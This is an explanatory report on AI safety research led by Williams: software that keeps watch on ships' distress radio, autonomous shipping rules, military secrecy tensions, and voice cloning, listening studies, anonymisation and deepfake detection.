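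The bottom-up example was the AI safety roadmap of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. It covers one industry, where officials can learn from particular uses, starting with less risky ones. The top-down example was ARIA, a National Institute of Standards and Technology programme for evaluating AI across many settings, including with ordinary users. Aviation regulators know which errors are dangerous in a cockpit, while general testing may reveal that the same model fails in similar ways elsewhere.

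In Canberra in March 2025, Wei reported on the Washington meeting, and participants at the Australian National University worked on a case study of AI for maritime radio. The team met again in London on 11 June 2025. The project page has summaries of the first two workshops but not the third, and Williams's post accompanying the London meeting does not include the participants' conclusions.

### Can software keep watch on a ship's radio?

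Under SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, large ships on international voyages must keep watch for distress calls. Radios already automate part of this by sounding an alarm when they receive a digital alert. Crews also listen to channel 16, the shared voice channel for distress and for calling other vessels, and this requires understanding language.

Suppose a fishing boat is sinking at night and its skipper calls for help. The officer on watch on a nearby cargo ship has several things to do:

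1. Hear the call, perhaps through static, engine noise and other people talking.
2. Understand it. "Mayday" means grave and immediate danger, while "pan-pan" means an urgent problem that is less serious. The officer also needs the boat's name and position, what is wrong and how many people are aboard, from a skipper who may be panicking or speak little English.
3. Decide whether to answer. Near a coast, the officer first gives the coastguard a chance to reply.
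4. If nobody else replies, acknowledge the call, check the position and pass the message on.
5. Tell the captain and record the call. A captain who can help must go to the boat, and one who cannot must record the reason.

Software could just listen, and alert the officer when it detects a distress call. It could also transcribe the call, or speak to the skipper itself. Each addition creates new ways to fail. If the software mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" in the minutes of latitude, it puts the boat 35 nautical miles from its real position. People make this mistake too, which is why they repeat positions back. The software would have to do the same, and call for a person when it was unsure.

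Accuracy alone would be a misleading test. If one message in 1,000 is a distress call, software that ignores every message is right 99.9% of the time. Software that catches every distress call but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages produces about ten false alarms for each real distress call, and after a few weeks the officer may stop paying attention to the alerts. A regulator therefore needs to know separately how many distress calls the software misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

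Williams compared watchkeeping software to cognitive radio, in which a radio senses the frequencies around it and adjusts itself. Watchkeeping software must also respond in language, cope with more varied conditions and work with older equipment. A skipper may be using a 20-year-old handset and may not know that a machine is answering.

One of the project's tasks was comparing people working alone with people working alongside AI. To test the radio software, researchers could play the same recordings to officers with and without it. The software might help a tired officer notice a faint call, but it might also lead the officer to stop listening. A talk listed in the Autonomous Ship Conference's *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* (2025) addressed a related danger, that operators lose their skills when their work changes from running a ship to monitoring it, which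 a test on the first day would not detect.

Williams has written that maritime rules must still hold when fully autonomous vessels are at sea. A ship with no crew cannot follow some of these rules literally. SOLAS, for example, requires ships to carry people qualified to handle distress communications. A crewless ship could relay the fishing boat's call and stay nearby, but might have no way to pull anyone out of the water. Regulators would have to decide whether a qualified operator on shore is good enough, and what the duty to help means for a ship that can fulfil only part of it.

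The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a binding one in 2032. In March 2026, the University of York's *Institute hosts workshop on future of maritime autonomous systems* (2026) described safe deployment at sea as one of the sector's biggest challenges.

### Openness and military advantage

The three countries in the partnership are also the members of AUKUS, a defence pact they announced in 2021. Its first pillar concerns nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers advanced military technology, including AI and autonomous systems. In her March 2025 slides, Williams described the project as aligned with the second pillar and listed "protecting military advantage while being publicly forthright" among its principles. The project also had military partners.

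These aims can conflict. Suppose the team found that a certain kind of interference made watchkeeping software miss distress calls. Shipowners and coastguards would need to know, but an enemy could use the same information against naval vessels with similar software.

The slides also mention exploring "proxy problems", which probably means studying a civilian task that resembles a military one. Maritime radio is well suited to this because its rules are public and civilian emergencies can be discussed openly. But the results may not apply to a warship, which may face jamming and sometimes has to keep radio silence. And if the team leaves something out of a public report for military reasons, readers may not realise that it is missing.

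Computer security researchers partly solve this problem by often telling the maker about a flaw privately, then publishing it after allowing time for a repair. A safety project could do the same and state openly when it is withholding details. That would not help if a government wanted to keep the flaw secret permanently, and the project's public material does not explain who would decide then.

### The missing toolkit

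The toolkit was due in late 2025. Williams planned to include advice on building environments to test how well an AI system performs before a regulator sets requirements for it. It would also include step-by-step decision guides for new technologies, advice on accounting for cultural differences when assessing safety, and help with borrowing ideas from other regulators. For example, a maritime agency considering radio software might learn from how aviation authorities approve automated cockpit equipment.

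The team does not appear to have published the toolkit. The only outputs on the project page are the two workshop summaries, and the University of Southampton's *RAI UK International Partnership* lists none. In its 2025 annual report, RAi UK credits the project with identifying gaps in AI safety, assurance and certification, but does not mention a toolkit. RAi UK published a white paper on toolkits for responsible AI in October 2025, but it came from a different project, led by Marina Jirotka at Oxford. The team may have given its advice to regulators privately, in which case nobody else could use or check it.

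## Voice cloning and audio deepfakes: what Williams and the programmes contribute

In September 2023, Williams explained on the Living With AI Podcast that a voice clone needs little recorded speech and that there were few rules about making one. The Hub's response to the government that year had not discussed synthetic speech.

### What a few seconds of speech can do

Williams said one technique needed only three to five seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice. She thought the clone would probably get past some banks' security checks but would probably not convince the speaker's mother. Short, simple statements were already easy to clone, but a person's mannerisms and ways of hesitating are hard to copy.

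A bank's software can be easier to fool than a relative because it only checks how similar two samples of speech are. When a customer enrols, the software turns her speech into a list of numbers. On later calls it makes a new list, compares it with the first, and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more clones but also shuts out the customer when she has a cold or a bad line. If the bank sets the threshold low enough to accept her on those calls, a clone only has to score about as well as she does then.

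Williams compared the uniqueness of a person's vocal tract to a fingerprint. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject that comparison in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* because people produce speech anew each time they talk, and it varies with mood, health, age and microphone. They trace the popularity of "voiceprints" to Lawrence Kersta, who in 1962 reported identifying speakers with 99.65% accuracy by comparing pictures of their speech. His tests used isolated words and a fixed group of speakers. Yang and colleagues accept that software can tell speakers apart well under particular conditions, but not that everyone has a fixed and unique vocal pattern. For a bank, then, a match only makes it more probable that the caller is the customer, and a good clone can make an impostor seem more likely to be that customer.

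### Restored voices and the voices of the dead

Some of the algorithms used to impersonate people are also used to restore lost voices. The British startup Sonantic made a synthetic voice for the actor Val Kilmer, who had lost much of his own to throat cancer. The same kind of software could help a stranger impersonate him, and the important difference between the two uses is whether he agreed.

Dead people cannot be asked whether they consent to the use of their voices. Williams gave the example of Paul Walker, who died before finishing a *Fast and Furious* film. As she recalled it, the film-makers had his family's consent and used pieces of his voice from earlier films, together with a relative's voice. She said "we don't know and we will never know" whether Walker would have agreed. She also raised the possibility of connecting a dead relative's voice to a language model so that people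 could talk to it, and added that being able to build something is not a reason to build it.

Williams described this area as unregulated, which is slightly too strong for Britain. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and data protection law covers recordings of identifiable living people. Data protection law does not cover the dead, so a family that objects to a clone of a dead grandmother's voice cannot rely on it.

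In November 2023 the research group Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) announced a project on these questions by Williams and Sebastian Stein. CCAIS's *Understanding and Developing Trustworthy Audio* (2023) names misinformation and blackmail as the main dangers and notes that there were few international standards for preventing or detecting deepfakes. The project aimed to find out how the public views its human rights in relation to audio AI, and to inform regulators and standards bodies.

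That is close to the aim of the TAS Hub's audio survey. The announcement came two months after Williams said the survey was wrapping up, so it may describe the same work or a continuation of it. But the announcement doesn't mention the Hub or any other funder, so there isn't enough evidence to count the project as a TAS Hub output.

### Would a clone fool the speaker's mother?

Most listening experiments use the voices of strangers. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) reports an early one, in which 472 people played an online game, hearing one clip at a time and deciding whether it was real. The Bavarian government and a German federal ministry supported the research, so it was not a TAS Hub project.

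*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the game with 1,768 players and 138 speech generators, up from 13. Two other studies tested clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used clones of 220 Americans, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used clones of 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

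| Study | Listeners | Fake voices | Fakes recognised (%) | Real voices recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 472 | 13 generators | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 generators | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones of 220 people | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | Clones of 40 people | 42 | 62 |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 50 | Clones of 40 people | 30 | 72 |

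The 71.2% figure from the 2026 game includes results for many older generators. For commercial generators, the figure was 61.3%, close to what Barrington and colleagues found. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners mistook most of the clones for real people. But the researchers had cut breaths and hesitations from every recording, real or cloned, which removed some of the mannerisms that Williams expected would reveal a fake.

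Adding hesitations to a script does not necessarily help listeners tell artificial voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote "uh", "um" and pauses into scam scripts and had both people and software read them. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and many took the hesitations as a sign of a human speaker. The experiment used two artificial voices and two human ones. Neither artificial voice imitated a particular person, which would be harder because the hesitations would have to come where that person would make them.

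Players in the 2026 game also recognised fewer of the real voices than in 2021, and Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust genuine speech. The game itself may have caused part of this drop. Lavan and colleagues played the same human recordings to two groups of listeners. The recordings were judged human 81% of the time when the other voices were less convincing AI ones, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. Better fakes may make players suspicious of every voice in the game without making them doubt a message from a friend. The real clips in 2026 also came from different collections than those in 2021, which could explain some of the drop.

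A mother answering the telephone is working out who is calling, not trying to spot AI. In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the speaker was the same, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. However, these listeners had heard each voice for only a few seconds, while a mother has known her child's for years.

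People seem to notice something wrong with clones of voices they know. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The friends found the clones no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. One possible reason is that the software smooths out a person's accent and style. Followers of two social media creators made similar comments in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026). They often recognised the voice but pointed out where it differed. In that study the voice came from a stiff animated character, which may have made listeners more critical.

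Other results are less reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier listening studies. In one, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing Williams's remark, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive. The sample was too small to estimate how often such a call would work. Participants thought it would be especially effective in a family emergency.

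Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) presents a scam against Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, as a case of voice cloning. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played a short recording of what sounded like her daughter in a panic. Del Mastro wired him $5,400. She discovered the truth only when she called her daughter, who was at work.

The man did the talking, so the fake voice didn't have to hold a conversation. Williams may still be right about a long, calm call with a clone made from five seconds of audio. But cloning has improved since 2023, and a scammer can avoid a long call.

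### Hiding a voice

Voice anonymisation replaces the speaker's voice in a recording with an artificial one, such as an average of many other people's voices. This makes the recording less useful to anyone who wants to identify or copy the speaker.

Suppose a hospital wants to share recordings of patients describing their symptoms. If it anonymises the voices first, a company that receives the files should find it hard to match a patient to her videos online, and anyone who clones the voice in a file will get one that belongs to nobody. But anonymisation keeps the words, and the patient may have mentioned her village or employer. Her accent and rhythm may also survive. Flattening the rhythm would hide her better, but it might remove the signs of illness that the researchers wanted to study.

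How well the disguise works also depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who compares the disguised file directly with the patient's real voice may find no match. A more careful attacker would get the same software, run the patient's online videos through it, and compare the results with the disguised file. Testing against only the first kind of attacker will make the system look safer than it is.

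People and software also recognise voices differently, a complication that Williams's TAS Hub project studied. According to the University of Southampton's *TAS Hub* page, the project investigated why some voices are harder to anonymise than others and how this affects trust. Software might fail to match the patient's voice while an old friend recognises her from the way she tells a story. Lowering the pitch might fool the friend but not the software. The project team considered it unclear which kind of measurement should count as the truth, and the sensible choice depends on whom the patient is hiding from.

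Anonymisation has to happen before a recording is shared or leaked. It does not protect people whose voices are already on YouTube, as Williams said hers was, and it does not help anyone work out whether a voice on the telephone is real.

### Rights or detectors?

In the two programmes, Williams has worked more on what people want done with their voices, and what rules should follow, than on software for detecting fakes. This emphasis makes sense because even a perfect detector would flag both Val Kilmer's synthetic voice and a scammer's. Deciding which is acceptable requires rules about consent, and those rules should reflect what the public thinks. Almost everyone in the Hub's pilot survey wanted to know if someone had used their voice, but a detector can help with that only if it is given the cloned audio.

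Detectors are also less dependable than their scores suggest, as Williams found in her own research. In the 2021 game, one program scored 95%, well above the human players, but it relied on a flaw in the data that let it identify fake clips by the length of the silence around the speech. A second program that worked without those silences did about as well as people.

The newer detector in the 2026 game scored 94.5% overall, but 83.7% on speech from generators built like language models. If its overall error rate applied to genuine telephone calls, it would wrongly flag about 55 in every 1,000. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes reliable detection as a largely unresolved problem because new cloning methods keep appearing.

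However, scammers will not ask for consent even if the law requires it, and rules about voices need some means of enforcement. If a company uses an actor's cloned voice in an advertisement and claims that it hired an impressionist, the actor has to prove otherwise, which a good detector would help with but surveys of public attitudes cannot. So the emphasis on rights is reasonable for projects with small grants and one-year timetables, but it depends on other people continuing to work on detection.

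Families can take some precautions without either. They can agree on a secret word that a scammer could not guess, as participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* suggested, or hang up and call the person's usual number, which would have saved Del Mastro her money. Both work only if people know that such scams exist. Nearly 46% of British adults did not, according to a Starling Bank survey reported in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. The survey also found that voice-cloning scams had targeted 28%, but this figure is uncertain because people who cannot recognise a clone cannot reliably report one.

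Williams has done some of this public education herself, on the Hub's podcast and in a May 2024 interview with *Newsround*, the BBC's news programme for children. In the interview, she discussed how easily people can make deepfakes and how the technology could help people with disabilities (CCAIS's *BBC interview on deepfakes* (2024)).

### Detection work outside the programmes

Williams has continued to work on detection with backing from outside the TAS Hub and RAi UK. According to her OECD conference biography, she led a winning Southampton team in the Home Office's 2024 Deepfake Detection Challenge.

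In August 2026 Williams and Ben Gibb-Reid, a linguist at the University of York, announced a study of whether the public can tell the actor Sir Michael Caine's voice from an AI replica. York's YorVoice project is funding the study. Participants will compare genuine recordings with a replica that ElevenLabs created under licence (University of York, *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research*, 2026). The researchers will look for features of speech that distinguish the replica from the real voice.

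Many British listeners have heard Caine's voice for decades, so the study could help fill the gap between experiments on strangers and the question of the speaker's mother. It will need well-matched recordings, because a clip from an old film may sound genuine just because it is old. An official replica may also be much better than anything a scammer could make from a few seconds of audio, in which case the results would apply more to the best clones than to typical ones.

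The researchers also hope to strengthen protection for performers. Caine has a licence that sets out who may use his voice, and he pursues unauthorised uses of his name and image. English law has traditionally given people no separate right to their own voice, although a celebrity may have a claim if an advertisement falsely suggests an endorsement. Someone who isn't famous would find that claim much harder to make, because few customers would recognise the voice.
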